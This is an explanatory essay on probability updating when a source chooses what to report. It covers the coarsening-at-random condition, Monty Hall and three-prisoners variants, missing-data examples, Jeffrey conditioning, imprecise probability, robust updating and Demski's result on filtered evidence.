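Now suppose there are exactly two possible reports, U1 and U2. The source always makes one of them and sometimes makes each. Suppose too that the probability that both are true is strictly between 0 and 1. There must then be a world in which only one is true, say U1. The condition leads to a contradiction in four steps:

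1. In the world where only U1 is true, the source has to report U1, so it does so with probability 1.
2. By CAR, the source must also report U1 with probability 1 in the worlds where both are true.
3. It therefore never reports U2 in those worlds.
4. By CAR again, it never reports U2 in any world, which contradicts the assumption that it sometimes does.

The condition can hold only if the two reports are never true together or always true together. If they are always true together, naive conditioning on either one leaves the probabilities unchanged.

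In Grünwald and Halpern's version of the three prisoners problem, two of a, b and c will die, and the jailer tells a that one of the other two, either b or c, will die. If a goes free, which has probability 1/3, the jailer can truthfully name either one. So whatever rule the jailer follows, naive conditioning cannot be right for both of his answers. If he names b whenever he can, naive conditioning is right when he names b but badly wrong when he names c.

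Jaeger gives a quick way to spot such cases without using any probabilities. CAR fails if the list of things the source might say in one possible world contains everything on the list for another world and something more. Under CAR, the shared reports would have the same probability in both worlds, so if the probabilities on the shorter list add up to 1, those on the longer list would add up to more than 1. CAR fails for the jailer, for example, because he can name only b if c is to go free, but can name either b or c if a is. The test is useful because people often know what a source could have said without knowing how often it would have said it.

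### The matrix test

Grünwald and Halpern also give a general test for whether CAR is possible. They draw up a matrix with a row for each kind of world and a column for each possible report, and enter 1 where the report is true and 0 where it is false. Under CAR, the source makes a given report with the same probability in every kind of world where it is true. The source makes exactly one report, so the probabilities of the true reports in each row must add up to 1, which gives one equation per row. CAR is possible if and only if these equations have a solution without negative numbers.

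For the jailer, let B be the probability that he names b when he truthfully can, and let C be the same probability for c. The equations are B = 1, C = 1 and B + C = 1, which have no solution.

With three reports, the equations can have a solution. Jaeger describes a variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant has privately chosen door 1 but has not told the host. The host decides to help, a decision that does not depend on where the car is, and opens a door with a goat behind it. He could open any of the three doors, and exactly two of the three possible reports are true wherever the car is.

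| Car is behind | "Goat behind 1" | "Goat behind 2" | "Goat behind 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the host opens doors 1, 2 and 3 when they hide goats. The rows give y + z = 1, x + z = 1 and x + y = 1, so x = y = z = 1/2. The condition therefore holds if he chooses between the two goats with a fair coin. Unlike the ordinary host, he may then open door 1. A contestant who sees him open door 2 should give doors 1 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each, and gains nothing by switching.

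The exact value of 1/2 matters. Suppose instead that the host opens the lower-numbered of the two doors without the car two-thirds of the time (an invented figure). He then opens door 2 with probability 2/3 if the car is behind door 1, but only 1/3 if it is behind door 3. After seeing door 2 open, the contestant should give door 1 a probability of 2/3.

The equations do not contain the prior probabilities of the worlds, so if they have a solution, some reporting rule satisfies CAR whatever the prior is. If they have no solution, no rule can satisfy CAR unless some of the worlds in the matrix have prior probability zero. Grünwald and Halpern work through every case with three reports, each of which the source sometimes makes. CAR is possible only if the number of true reports is the same in every world, or if each world has either one particular report true by itself or the other two true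 together.

With more reports, CAR can fail in less obvious ways. One of Jaeger's examples has six reports, which we can arrange in a grid of two rows and three columns. There are five worlds, one for each row and column, and the reports true in a world are those in its row or column. No world's list contains another's, so the shortcut doesn't rule CAR out. But CAR would require the probabilities in every row and every column to add up to 1. The six probabilities would then total 2 when added by rows and 3 when added by columns, which is impossible.

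### Choosing a sensor without looking

What would a source have to do to satisfy the condition when its possible reports overlap? Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure called CARgen, which uses a collection of sensors. A sensor divides the worlds into groups that don't overlap, and its reading is the group that contains the actual world. The procedure has three steps:

1. Nature picks the world.
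2. The experimenter picks a sensor at random, with fixed probabilities that do not depend on the world.
3. The experimenter reports that sensor's reading.

For example, one sensor shows whether a die landed on an odd or an even number, and another shows whether the number was low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6). The experimenter tosses a coin to decide which to read. If the die shows 2, she reports "even" after heads and "low" after tails. These reports overlap, but "even" has probability 1/2 whether the number is 2, 4 or 6, so someone who hears it can just rule out the odd numbers. In general, a report has the same probability in every world where it is true, namely the total probability of the sensors that could give it.

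The result changes if she looks at the die before choosing a sensor. Suppose she reports "even" whenever she can, and reads the other sensor only for odd numbers. "Low" then means 1 or 3, but a listener who conditions only on the roll being low still gives 2 a probability of 1/3.

Random Monty also follows CARgen. He chooses between door 2 and door 3 without using any information about where the car is. Opening door 3 is a sensor that distinguishes a car behind door 3 from a car behind door 1 or door 2, so the naive answer of 1/2 is correct in his game.

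The questions can also depend on earlier answers. In a scheme that Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins described in 1997, an investigator asks a question, uses the answer to decide whether to stop or what to ask next, and finally reports everything learned. Jaeger shows that this scheme and CARgen can produce exactly the same distributions. Optional stopping was similarly harmless because the researcher based her decision only on data she also reported.

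### Discarding some readings

CARgen cannot reproduce the host who tosses a fair coin between two goats. Any two of his three possible reports overlap, so no sensor can have them as its groups. Grünwald and Halpern therefore add the option of throwing a reading away, and call the extended procedure CARgen*:

1. The experimenter fixes the probability of using each sensor and, for each possible reading, the probability of discarding it. She sets these so that the overall chance of discarding a reading is the same in every world.
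2. Nature picks the world.
3. The experimenter picks a sensor at random and takes a reading.
4. She discards the reading with the probability fixed for it and returns to step 3. Otherwise she reports it and stops.

In the three-door problem, the host can pick a door at random and look behind it. If he finds the car, he closes the door, says nothing and picks again. If he finds a goat, he shows it to the contestant. The chance of discarding a door is 1/3 wherever the car is, so the procedure meets the requirement in step 1, and he is equally likely to show either goat.

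We can describe the ordinary Monty Hall host in the same way, except that he also discards the contestant's door. If the car is behind door 1, he discards only that door, so the chance of discarding is 1/3. If the car is behind door 2 or door 3, he discards either of two doors, so the chance is 2/3. The chance of discarding depends on where the car is, so the requirement in step 1 fails.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that CARgen* can produce exactly the distributions that satisfy CAR. They consider the procedure legitimate because an experimenter could carry out each step using only the readings she has taken. Jaeger offers a simpler procedure that can produce the same distributions. Someone proposes a set of worlds at random, tests whether it contains the actual world, and tries again if it does not.

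Jaeger doubts that procedures of this kind arise naturally, because they satisfy CAR only when their probabilities are exact. A slight change, such as a bias in the host's coin, is enough to violate it. CARgen satisfies CAR whatever the probabilities of the sensors are. Jaeger proves that, under his definition of robustness, only procedures that produce the same distributions as CARgen are robust. Statisticians call the narrower condition that these robust procedures satisfy coarsening completely at random.

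Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, view fair coins more favorably, since they already exist and do not need tuning. They describe a source that has a collection of sets, with every world in the same number of sets, and picks among the sets containing the actual world with equal probability. The three possible reports about goats form such a collection, with each world in two of them. A source that chooses at random among several collections can produce every distribution that satisfies CAR. But with nine worlds, some distributions need a collection in which each world belongs to 34 sets, counting repetitions, and this number can grow exponentially as worlds are added.

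Gill and Grünwald therefore agree with Jaeger that distributions which satisfy CAR but not the narrower condition will be very rare in practice. So naive conditioning is usually safe if the source chose what to look at without knowing what it would find, or knowing only things that it also reported. If the source saw more than it reported and then chose what to say, naive conditioning is correct only if the probabilities happen to balance.

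### Missing data

Statisticians developed the condition to deal with gaps in data. Donald Rubin defined "missing at random" in 1976, and Philip Dawid and James Dickey studied selectively reported data in 1977. In 1991, Daniel Heitjan and Rubin arrived at coarsening at random by extending the idea from missing values to any observation that narrows the truth to a set of possibilities.

Data are missing at random if a given pattern of gaps is equally probable for all complete records that agree with the values observed. In Jaeger's example, doctors give every patient one test, and give a second only to those who test positive. The gaps depend on the patients' health. But everyone who tests negative on the first test lacks a second result, whatever it would have been, so the gap adds no information beyond the recorded first result. If the doctors had instead skipped the second test for patients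 who looked well, and had not recorded that impression, the gaps could have carried information about the missing results.

Grünwald and Halpern adapt another example from work by Daniel Scharfstein, Michael Daniels and Robins. Researchers give patients a new drug every week and measure their blood pressure before and after the trial, but some patients drop out before the second measurement. The researchers know the exact change in blood pressure for each patient who stays, while a dropout's "report" is compatible with every possible change. CAR holds if the chance of dropping out is the same whatever the change would have been. The researchers can then use the patients who stayed to estimate the drug's effect on everyone. Scharfstein and his colleagues discuss a real study in which physicians judged that the effect on dropouts was very different from the effect on patients who stayed.

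The following invented figures for a trial with 300 patients show how much this can matter.

| | Dropout depends on improvement | Dropout does not depend on improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who improve | 150 | 200 |
| Patients who do not | 150 | 100 |
| Improvers who drop out | 30 (20%) | 80 (40%) |
| Others who drop out | 90 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
| Improvers who stay | 120 | 120 |
| Others who stay | 60 | 60 |

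In both columns, the researchers see 120 patients who improved, 60 who did not, and 120 dropouts. If they assume CAR, they conclude that two-thirds of patients improve. That is correct in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column only half improve. The researchers cannot tell from the data which column describes their patients.

### Why the reports cannot test the condition

Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved a general version of this result for finite sets of worlds. Whatever the frequencies of the reports, some distribution that satisfies CAR would produce them exactly. So even an unlimited record of a source's reports cannot refute CAR. Grünwald and Halpern quote Gill, van der Laan and Robins's summary, "CAR is everything", and contrast it with their own finding that "sometimes CAR is nothing".

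The two results are compatible because the distribution that fits the reports may give probability 0 to worlds that we know are possible. Suppose that over many cases the jailer names b half the time and c half the time. CAR fits this record if the asker always goes free, since the jailer could then be choosing with a fair coin. It also fits if the asker always dies, since no case is then compatible with both answers. CAR fails if the asker goes free in only some cases. The record of answers does not rule out either possibility that fits CAR, but anyone who knows that the asker goes free in a third of cases can rule out both, and therefore CAR.

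So testing the condition takes some knowledge beyond the reports, either of the world or of how the data arose. Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, gives a medical example. Each person visits a doctor once during a year, and the doctor records the date and whether a certain disease has begun. Here, CAR means that the date of the visit is independent of the date of onset. The finite result does not apply, because its proof relies on being able to allow other kinds of report, and the doctor can record only whether the disease has begun by the visit.

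Anyone who visits in the first half of the year and already has the disease must have had their onset in the first half. Anyone who visits in the second half and is still healthy must have a later onset, also in the second half. Let v be the probability of a visit in the first half, and d the probability of onset in the first half. If the two dates are independent, the proportion of people in the first group is at most v × d, and the proportion in the second is at most (1 − v) × (1 − d). The product of the two proportions is therefore at most v(1 − v) × d(1 − d), which can't exceed 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

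Suppose the records showed 40% of people in each group (an invented figure). The product would be 0.16, which is above 1/16, so the condition would be false, perhaps because people were going to the doctor when they had fallen ill. But a product below 1/16 would not show that the condition is true. Cator points out that the data can sometimes refute CAR but never verify it.

Researchers face a similar problem when they estimate facts about individuals from group totals, such as when they use district results to estimate how different kinds of people voted. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) shows that a version of CAR for such data has a testable consequence. After allowing for the districts' other recorded characteristics, the average outcome should vary linearly with the make-up of their populations. The paper proposes a test for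 this, but still recommends that researchers always carry out a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much bias a violation of a given size would cause. A failed test does not show how large the violation is, or how far off the estimate is likely to be.

### Reports that give probabilities

Some reports do not pick out a set of worlds. Suppose someone glimpses a die in poor light and reports a 70% chance that the number is even. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, gives the even numbers a total probability of 0.7 and the odd numbers 0.3, and keeps the proportions within each group unchanged. For groups U1 to Un with reported probabilities α1 to αn, the new probability of any event V is

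α1 × P(V | U1) + ... + αn × P(V | Un)

Grünwald and Halpern assume that the reported probabilities are accurate, so the number is even in 70% of the cases where the observer reports "70% even". They show that Jeffrey conditioning is then correct if the report is equally probable for all worlds within a group. The report may be more probable for a 2 than for a 3, but it must be equally probable for 2, 4 and 6. An observer who tends to say "70% even" when she sees something that looks like a 6 would violate this condition.

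Jeffrey conditioning requires groups that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. For other reports, a common method is minimum relative entropy updating, which chooses the distribution closest to the prior among those consistent with the report. The distance of a distribution P′ from the prior P is the sum, over all worlds w, of P′(w) × log(P′(w) / P(w)). When Jeffrey conditioning applies, the two methods give the same result.

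Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem (1981) shows how minimum relative entropy can go wrong. Judy Benjamin is lost in a region divided into Blue and Red territory. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Just before her radio fails, her headquarters tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

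Minimum relative entropy raises Judy's probability of being in Blue territory from 1/2 to about 0.53, even though the message does not seem to bear on whether she is in Red or Blue. Her probability would also have risen if the odds had been 1:3, or anything else except 1:1. Judy could therefore know before the message arrived that her probability of Blue would probably rise and could not fall. Naive conditioning leads to a similar mistake in the three prisoners puzzle, where it moves the asker's chance of survival in the same direction whichever name he hears.

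Adam Grove and Halpern built a larger model that includes what headquarters might have said, and in it the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Teddy Seidenfeld proved that no larger model can give the minimum relative entropy answer by conditioning. Grünwald and Halpern find the same kind of failure with simpler reports that give probabilities for two overlapping sets. If a source could give either of two such reports, minimizing relative entropy can't be right for both unless each reduces to a case of Jeffrey conditioning. They add that the method does much better when the report is an average over many outcomes, where it comes close to sophisticated conditioning.

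The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2010 that Judy's probability of being in Red territory should fall to 1/3. He based this on an analogy with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines how many times someone wakes up. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) replies that Bovens made the mistake Shafer had described. Judy should update on having received this message rather than one of the others she could have received.

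Suppose headquarters sends a simpler message, "If you are in Red territory, you are in the Headquarters Company area." Naive conditioning rules out one of the four quarters and gives Red a probability of 1/3. Now suppose headquarters always names one of the two companies, names the right one if Judy is in Red territory, and names the Headquarters Company with probability s if she is in Blue. She is in Red and gets this message with probability 1/4, and is in Blue and gets it with probability s/2, so her posterior for Red is 1/(1 + 2s). If headquarters chooses with a fair coin when she is in Blue, the posterior is 1/2, the same as before the message. It is 1/3 only if headquarters would always have named the Headquarters Company to someone in Blue territory.

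## What if the reporting rule is unknown?

People usually don't know the protocol their source follows. They then can't apply Shafer's strict standard, which requires a protocol, and have to rely on his weaker one, that nobody chose the information in a systematically biased way. Such bias can enter when the source decides what to pass on. It can also enter when the person reasoning decides which part of their knowledge to use as the prior and which part to treat as new evidence. Shafer observes that nature doesn't make this division, and that in almost any serious Bayesian study, the "new" evidence is already in when the researchers look for material on which to base their priors.

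Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, pictures a protocol as a tree that branches wherever the observer might learn one thing or another. Suppose someone watches three coin tosses in order. There are 8 possible sequences and 256 events, since any set of sequences counts as an event. But the tree has only 15 points, counting the start and the final results. "Exactly two tosses were heads" is an event with probability 3/8, but it isn't a point in the tree, because nobody who watches the tosses learns just that. If a friend reports it, the tree doesn't show what else the friend might have said.

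Many Bayesians reply that people should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. Shafer thinks this requires a protocol, because people would need a probability for every way the learning could have gone. He considers it deceptive to leave that requirement implicit, since people often can't meet it. He concludes that updating is only one limited tool, and that unanticipated evidence requires other methods, such as the theory of belief functions that he and the statistician Arthur Dempster developed.

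### A prior over the rules

A Bayesian can give each possible reporting rule a probability. For a Monty Hall host who always reveals a goat, the unknown is q, the chance that he opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1. A contestant who knew q would give door 1 a probability of q/(1 + q). Suppose the contestant instead considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The average value is 1/2. Multiplying it by door 1's prior of 1/3 gives a 1/6 chance that the car is there and the host opens door 3. The probability that the car is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is still 1/3. The posterior for door 1 is therefore (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, the same as for a host who is known to be fair.

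Only the average of q matters here, so any prior with an average of 1/2 gives the same answer. Hosts with a high q open door 3 more often, so seeing door 3 open raises the average of q from 1/2 to 5/9. Averaging q/(1 + q) over the prior leaves out this update and gives about 0.31, which is wrong.

A contestant who knows the host chooses fairly and one who has no idea what he prefers give the same answer in the first game, but their answers can differ after they have watched others play. Suppose both have seen eight earlier games in which the player picked door 1, the car was there, and the host opened door 3. The contestant who is certain the host chooses fairly still gives door 1 a probability of 1/3. The one who started with the uniform prior now has an average q of 9/10, and gives door 1 a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47.

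The contestant may also doubt that the host always reveals a goat. Suppose, for illustration, that they assign 60% probability to the usual fair host, 20% to Random Monty, who opens door 2 or 3 at random, even if it hides the car, and 20% to Mean Monty, who opens a door only if the first choice was right. If the car is behind door 1, all three hosts have a 1/2 chance of opening door 3 to show a goat. If it is behind door 2, the chance is 1 for the usual host, 1/2 for Random Monty and 0 for Mean Monty, for a weighted average of 0.7. The posterior for door 1 is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.7), or 5/12, so the contestant should switch. With these three hosts, switching is better whenever the usual host is more probable than Mean Monty. The probability of Random Monty doesn't affect the decision, because he leaves the two doors equally likely.

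Leaving out a possible reporting rule can lead people to badly wrong conclusions. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about 100 tails. If people trust a reporter to be impartial, she can report only those tails and persuade them, without lying, that the coin favours tails.

A little doubt about how a reporter chooses what to show gives a listener a lot of protection against being misled. Suppose the listener thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 99% of the time or tails 99% of the time, and the reporter shows three flips, all tails. If the listener is certain that she picked the flips without looking, the likelihood ratio in favour of a tails bias is 99 × 99 × 99, or nearly a million. If the listener instead starts with a 1% probability that she shows only tails, the ratio falls to about 97,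 because such a reporter could find three tails whichever way the coin was biased. Showing more tails doesn't raise the ratio. With twenty, it is about 82, because an impartial reporter would have had an 18% chance of showing at least one head even if the coin favoured tails.

The drawback is that the numbers need some basis. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that nothing in the three prisoners story or in the guard's answer supports the assumption that he has no preference between the names he could give. They add that an intuitive assumption can be as unreasonable as any other. A uniform prior on q is less rigid, since experience can correct it, but in the first game it is based on just as little evidence.

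### Keeping a range

Someone who has no basis for choosing a value of q can instead represent their beliefs as a set of probability distributions, as in the theory of imprecise probability. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that any distribution in the set gives it. The generalized Bayes rule updates each distribution separately and then takes the new minimum and maximum.

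In Gong and Meng's version of the three prisoners problem, one of A, B and C will receive parole and the other two will die. The guard tells A that B will die. Let q be the probability that the guard names B if A will live. A's chance of living is then again q/(1 + q). If q can be anything from 0 to 1, A's chance can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

A began with a chance of exactly 1/3, so the guard's answer has made his belief less precise. The range would also have been 0 to 1/2 if the guard had named C. This effect, which statisticians call dilation, seems strange because A can know before asking that either answer will leave him with a vaguer opinion.

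Gong and Meng trace the effect to combining reporting rules that no single guard could follow at once. A's chance reaches 1/2 after the answer "B" only if the guard always names B when he can, and reaches 1/2 after "C" only if he always names C when he can. The two ranges leave out how the answers are connected. If a guard's "B" would put A's chance at x, his "C" would put it at (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x). For example, if his "B" would lower A's chance to 1/4, his "C" would raise it to 2/5. Weighted by how often he gives each answer, these average to 1/3.

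Gong and Meng also examine two other ways of updating a set of distributions, and both do worse on this puzzle. Dempster's rule, which comes from the theory of belief functions, gives A a chance of 1/2 whichever man the guard names. The Geometric rule gives 0 in both cases. Using either rule amounts to assuming one kind of guard after hearing "B" and the opposite kind after hearing "C".

Anyone who bets according to such a rule can be certain to lose money. Before the guard speaks, a bettor who thinks A has a 2/3 chance of dying will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A dies. After either answer, Dempster's rule puts A's chance of living at 1/2, so the bettor will also pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A lives. Together the tickets cost $1.05 and pay exactly $1. The generalized Bayes rule never leads to such a sure loss. Gong and Meng consider dilation fairly harmless when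 the probabilities are guides to betting, because a person with a wide range can decline bets whose price falls inside it. They find it more troubling when the range is an estimate of a true value, because the purpose of evidence is then to narrow the range.

The right update can also depend on what a witness meant. In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the boxer won and the coin landed heads, or the wrestler won and it landed tails. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability of heads goes from 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1, while Dempster's rule gives the boxer a 1/2 chance of having won. Gong and Meng think the first answer makes sense if the witness happened to see both results and noticed that they matched, and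 the second if the witness somehow knew that the coin decides the fight. They agree with Shafer that a protocol is needed, and argue that each updating rule implicitly assumes one.

A range is sometimes enough for a decision. A Monty Hall contestant who knows only that the car is behind door 1 with probability between 0 and 1/2 can safely switch. But suppose the car is worth $12,000 and a bystander can buy whatever is behind door 1 for $3,000. Its expected value is anywhere from $0 to $6,000, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy. Under the uniform prior, the expected value is $4,000, which favors buying. The case for switching also disappears if the host might be Mean Monty and the contestant can't say how likely that is, because the probability for door 1 could then be anything from 0 to 1.

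A more serious problem is that someone who starts with a completely open range can't learn from experience. Gong and Meng prove that the generalized Bayes rule never narrows a range of 0 to 1, however strong the data are. A contestant who admits every possible prior for q could watch the host open door 3 in a thousand games where the host had a choice, and would still have to admit every value except 0. This is because some priors in the set put so much probability on small values of q that even a thousand games wouldn't outweigh it. To learn anything, the contestant has to exclude some priors at the start, which takes some of the judgement the range was meant to avoid.

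Shafer welcomes imprecise probability as a return to the common sense of the 18th-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought that history, medicine and law mostly lie beyond mathematical demonstration. He is unsure whether Gong and Meng want people to choose an updating rule in advance and then follow the model, or to use their judgement after something unexpected has happened. He would prefer the second.

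### Preparing for the worst case

*Robust Probability Updating* looks for a single set of probabilities that will do reasonably well whatever the protocol is. It treats updating as a game in which a loss function sets the penalty for a bad prediction. The source chooses a protocol to make the listener's penalty as large as possible, and the listener chooses predictions to limit it.

In the earlier die example, the announcer sees the roll and names either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. Suppose that after a 3 or a 4 he names {1, 2, 3, 4} with probability α. When he names that set, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities in the proportion 1 : 1 : α : α, so the probability of a 3 is α/(2 + 2α). This equals the naive answer of 1/4 if he names the set whenever he can (α = 1), 1/6 if he chooses fairly (α = 1/2), and 0 if he avoids the set whenever he can (α = 0).

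The logarithmic loss function, a common choice, sets the penalty at log2(1/p), where p is the probability the listener gave to the number that came up. The penalty is 1 for a probability of 1/2, 2 for 1/4, and infinite for 0. The table shows the average penalty per throw for three listeners.

| The listener's prediction | Announcer chooses fairly | Announcer names {1, 2, 3, 4} whenever it is true |
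|---|---|---|
| Naive: 1/4 for each number in the set | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/6 each for 3 and 4; 1/3 each for the other two | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| Assumes that he names {1, 2, 3, 4} whenever it is true | infinite | 1.67 |

The second listener's average penalty is 1.92 whatever α is, because a 3 or a 4 gets a probability of 1/6 after either announcement, and each of the other numbers gets 1/3 after the only announcement that can follow it. No prediction does better than 1.92 against a fair announcer, so none can guarantee a lower average penalty. The naive listener does worse than the second against every announcer. The third listener does best if their assumption is right, but they give 3 and 4 a probability of 0 after hearing {3, 4, 5, 6}, so their average penalty is infinite if the announcer chooses fairly.

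The paper calls the property behind this guarantee reverse coarsening at random. It swaps the roles of worlds and reports in CAR, so that a world has the same probability after every report compatible with it. In the Monty Hall problem, this condition gives 1/3 to the contestant's door and 2/3 to the other closed door, the same answer as a uniform prior on q. The paper notes that its updates always match some prior over the source's behaviour, so a Bayesian could have reached them by starting from that prior.

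One drawback is that the best update can depend on the loss function. For games very similar to Monty Hall, the logarithmic penalty and one based on squared errors can lead to different probabilities. This is awkward if probabilities are supposed to express what someone believes, whatever they plan to do about it. The paper proves that the problem doesn't arise for a class of games that extends Monty Hall. It also doesn't arise for a gambler who bets on the same kind of game repeatedly, spreads the stakes over the possible outcomes and reinvests everything. That gambler's best strategy is the same whatever odds the bookmaker offers.

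Sources also rarely try to be as uninformative as they can. The paper says that a newspaper may want to sell copies, and a company may want to present its performance in the best light. It argues that the guarantee holds whatever the source wants. But someone who knows the direction of a source's bias can usually do better than the guarantee, as the third listener does when the assumption is correct. The method also needs a complete list of what the source might have said. A contestant who had never considered that the host might leave every door closed would get 1/3 from the method even when facing Mean Monty.

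### Changing the update rule

The philosopher Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, keeps the reported fact as the evidence and changes the rule for updating on it. In his main example, Al tosses a silver dollar, Betty tosses a Canadian dollar and Cleo tosses a euro. The news arrives that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. How probable is it that both did? Yablo describes three ways of getting the news:

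- **Unseen.** A curtain hides Al's and Betty's coins before they land, and a sign then says that it is not the case that neither landed heads. The probability that both did is 1/3.
- **Oneseen.** The observer sees the coin on the left land heads but can't tell whether it is Al's or Betty's. The other coin is hidden. The probability of two heads is 1/2.
- **Twoseen.** The observer sees a coin showing heads, the curtain closes and reopens, and a coin showing heads is there again. It may or may not be the same one. If the observer thinks it is equally likely to be the same coin or the other one, the probability of two heads is 3/4.

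Cleo's toss is independent of the others, so the probability that all three coins landed heads is half the probability that the other two did, or 1/6, 1/4 and 3/8 in the three cases. Conditioning on "at least one of the two landed heads" always gives 1/3 for two heads and 1/6 for three, so Yablo says it is right only in the first case.

His alternative, active conditioning, uses what he calls truthmakers, the particular facts that could make a statement true. Here they are Al's coin landing heads and Betty's coin landing heads. The observer lists which of these facts they might have seen, gives each possibility a probability, and takes the weighted average of the hypothesis's probability across the cases. In twoseen, there is a 1/4 chance that the observer saw Al's coin twice, a 1/4 chance that they saw Betty's coin twice, and a 1/2 chance that they saw both coins. The probability of two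 heads is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

An orthodox Bayesian would reply that the three observers have different evidence. Someone who sees the left-hand coin land heads has learned more than just that at least one coin landed heads, and should condition on everything they learned. Yablo says nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but he objects that a full description of the circumstances would be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could say in advance how probable each hypothesis would be given that description. He suspects that Bayesians work out the right answer first and then invent evidence that would produce it.

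That objection has some force for twoseen, where the observer must judge from two glimpses whether the coins were the same. Jeffrey conditioning is the usual way to handle such cases, and Yablo builds on it. The objection is much weaker for oneseen, because "The coin on the left landed heads" is a short sentence with a prior probability of 1/2, and ordinary conditioning on it gives the right answer.

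Yablo also argues that almost no evidence could count as total. Suppose someone learns E and also I, which is irrelevant to H. They have then learned "I or H", which is relevant to H, so E alone is incomplete. But conditioning on E and I together already takes "I or H" into account, because I implies it, and the probability of H is the same as it was given E.

Active conditioning doesn't remove the need for a protocol either. The answer of 1/2 in oneseen assumes that the left-hand coin would have been visible however it landed. Suppose instead that a stagehand looks at both coins and reveals one only if it shows heads, choosing at random if both do. The chance of seeing Al's coin was 1/2 if both coins landed heads, and 1 if only Al's did. The probability of two heads given that we see Al's coin is then 1/3, and the same goes for Betty's. Yablo's formula gives this answer only if the user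 includes the stagehand's rule in the probabilities it averages. Yablo makes the same point in a note, acknowledging that a fact might go unobserved because it doesn't obtain.

His rule does draw attention to how people phrase their reports. In an example he takes from Stephan Krämer, a sprain and a break each have a prior probability of 1/2 and are independent. A doctor says that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken." This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so conditioning on it leaves the probability of a break at 1/2. If the doctor's evidence is equally likely to be of a sprain alone or of both injuries, active conditioning raises the probability to 3/4. Sophisticated conditioning can also explain the increase, since a doctor with no reason to suspect a break would probably have just said "sprained." Yablo grants that a Bayesian could condition on the exact words and the manner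 of speaking, but he considers this a step back towards treating raw appearances as the evidence.

### When the source is too complex to model

All these methods assume that someone can work out what a model of the source implies. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this can be impossible even if the source follows a simple program. He considers a listener who hears an endless series of statements and meets four conditions:

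- The listener gives some probability to every list of statements that a computer program could produce.
- The listener believes that the speaker is honest, so that if the speaker says X, the probability of X is 1.
- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
- A computer program could calculate the listener's probabilities.

Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, in an order that a program generates. The conditions then lead to a contradiction:

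1. As the recital continues, it rules out programs that would have produced something else, so the listener becomes confident that the speaker is reciting this list. Say the probability reaches 0.9.
2. Every theorem is somewhere on the list. So for any theorem T, including one the speaker won't reach for a million years, the listener gives a probability of at least 0.9 to the speaker's saying T at some point.
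3. Since the listener believes that the speaker is honest, T itself must also have a probability of at least 0.9.
4. If the axioms disprove a statement, its negation is a theorem, so the statement has a probability of at most 0.1.
5. A program that calculated the listener's probabilities could therefore separate all the provable statements from all the disprovable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

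So no listener can meet all four conditions. The difficulty comes from the link between what the speaker will say and what is true, which forces the listener to have opinions now about statements far ahead on the list. The speaker's unpredictability isn't the cause, since the listener may be able to run the program and say what comes next.

A commenter asked why the listener couldn't be mistaken about which statements are theorems, and give a 1% probability to the speaker claiming T and 99% to claiming the opposite. Demski replied that this contradicts the listener's confidence in the list, because the list includes T.

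The reader then suggested that the real problem was assuming anyone could reason now about everything an endless process will produce, whether or not the speaker is honest. On this view, nobody can update perfectly on what a speaker says because nobody can have a perfect model of the speaker. Demski answered that each of his conditions, taken alone, is compatible with the listener having a perfect model of the speaker among their hypotheses. He added that in Bayesian probability a hypothesis implies all its consequences at once, so a listener can't accept it while waiting to find out what follows from it. Demski agreed with the reader's next wording, that you can't know why a speaker said X because in the worst case you would need to know everything the speaker will ever say.

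The result is a problem for the claim that an ideal reasoner should always condition on the report, if a computer must be able to imitate that reasoner. It doesn't affect the puzzles about doors, dice and prisoners, where the source makes one report from a short list and the model fits in a small table. In cases between these extremes, a listener can give up the first condition and consider only a few kinds of speaker, at the risk of leaving out the right one.

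## What do an advocate's chosen facts and silences show?

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* describes an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp are more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, but none is perfectly reliable. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a "clever arguer". The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, leaves out any that favour box A, and reads the sheet to a buyer.

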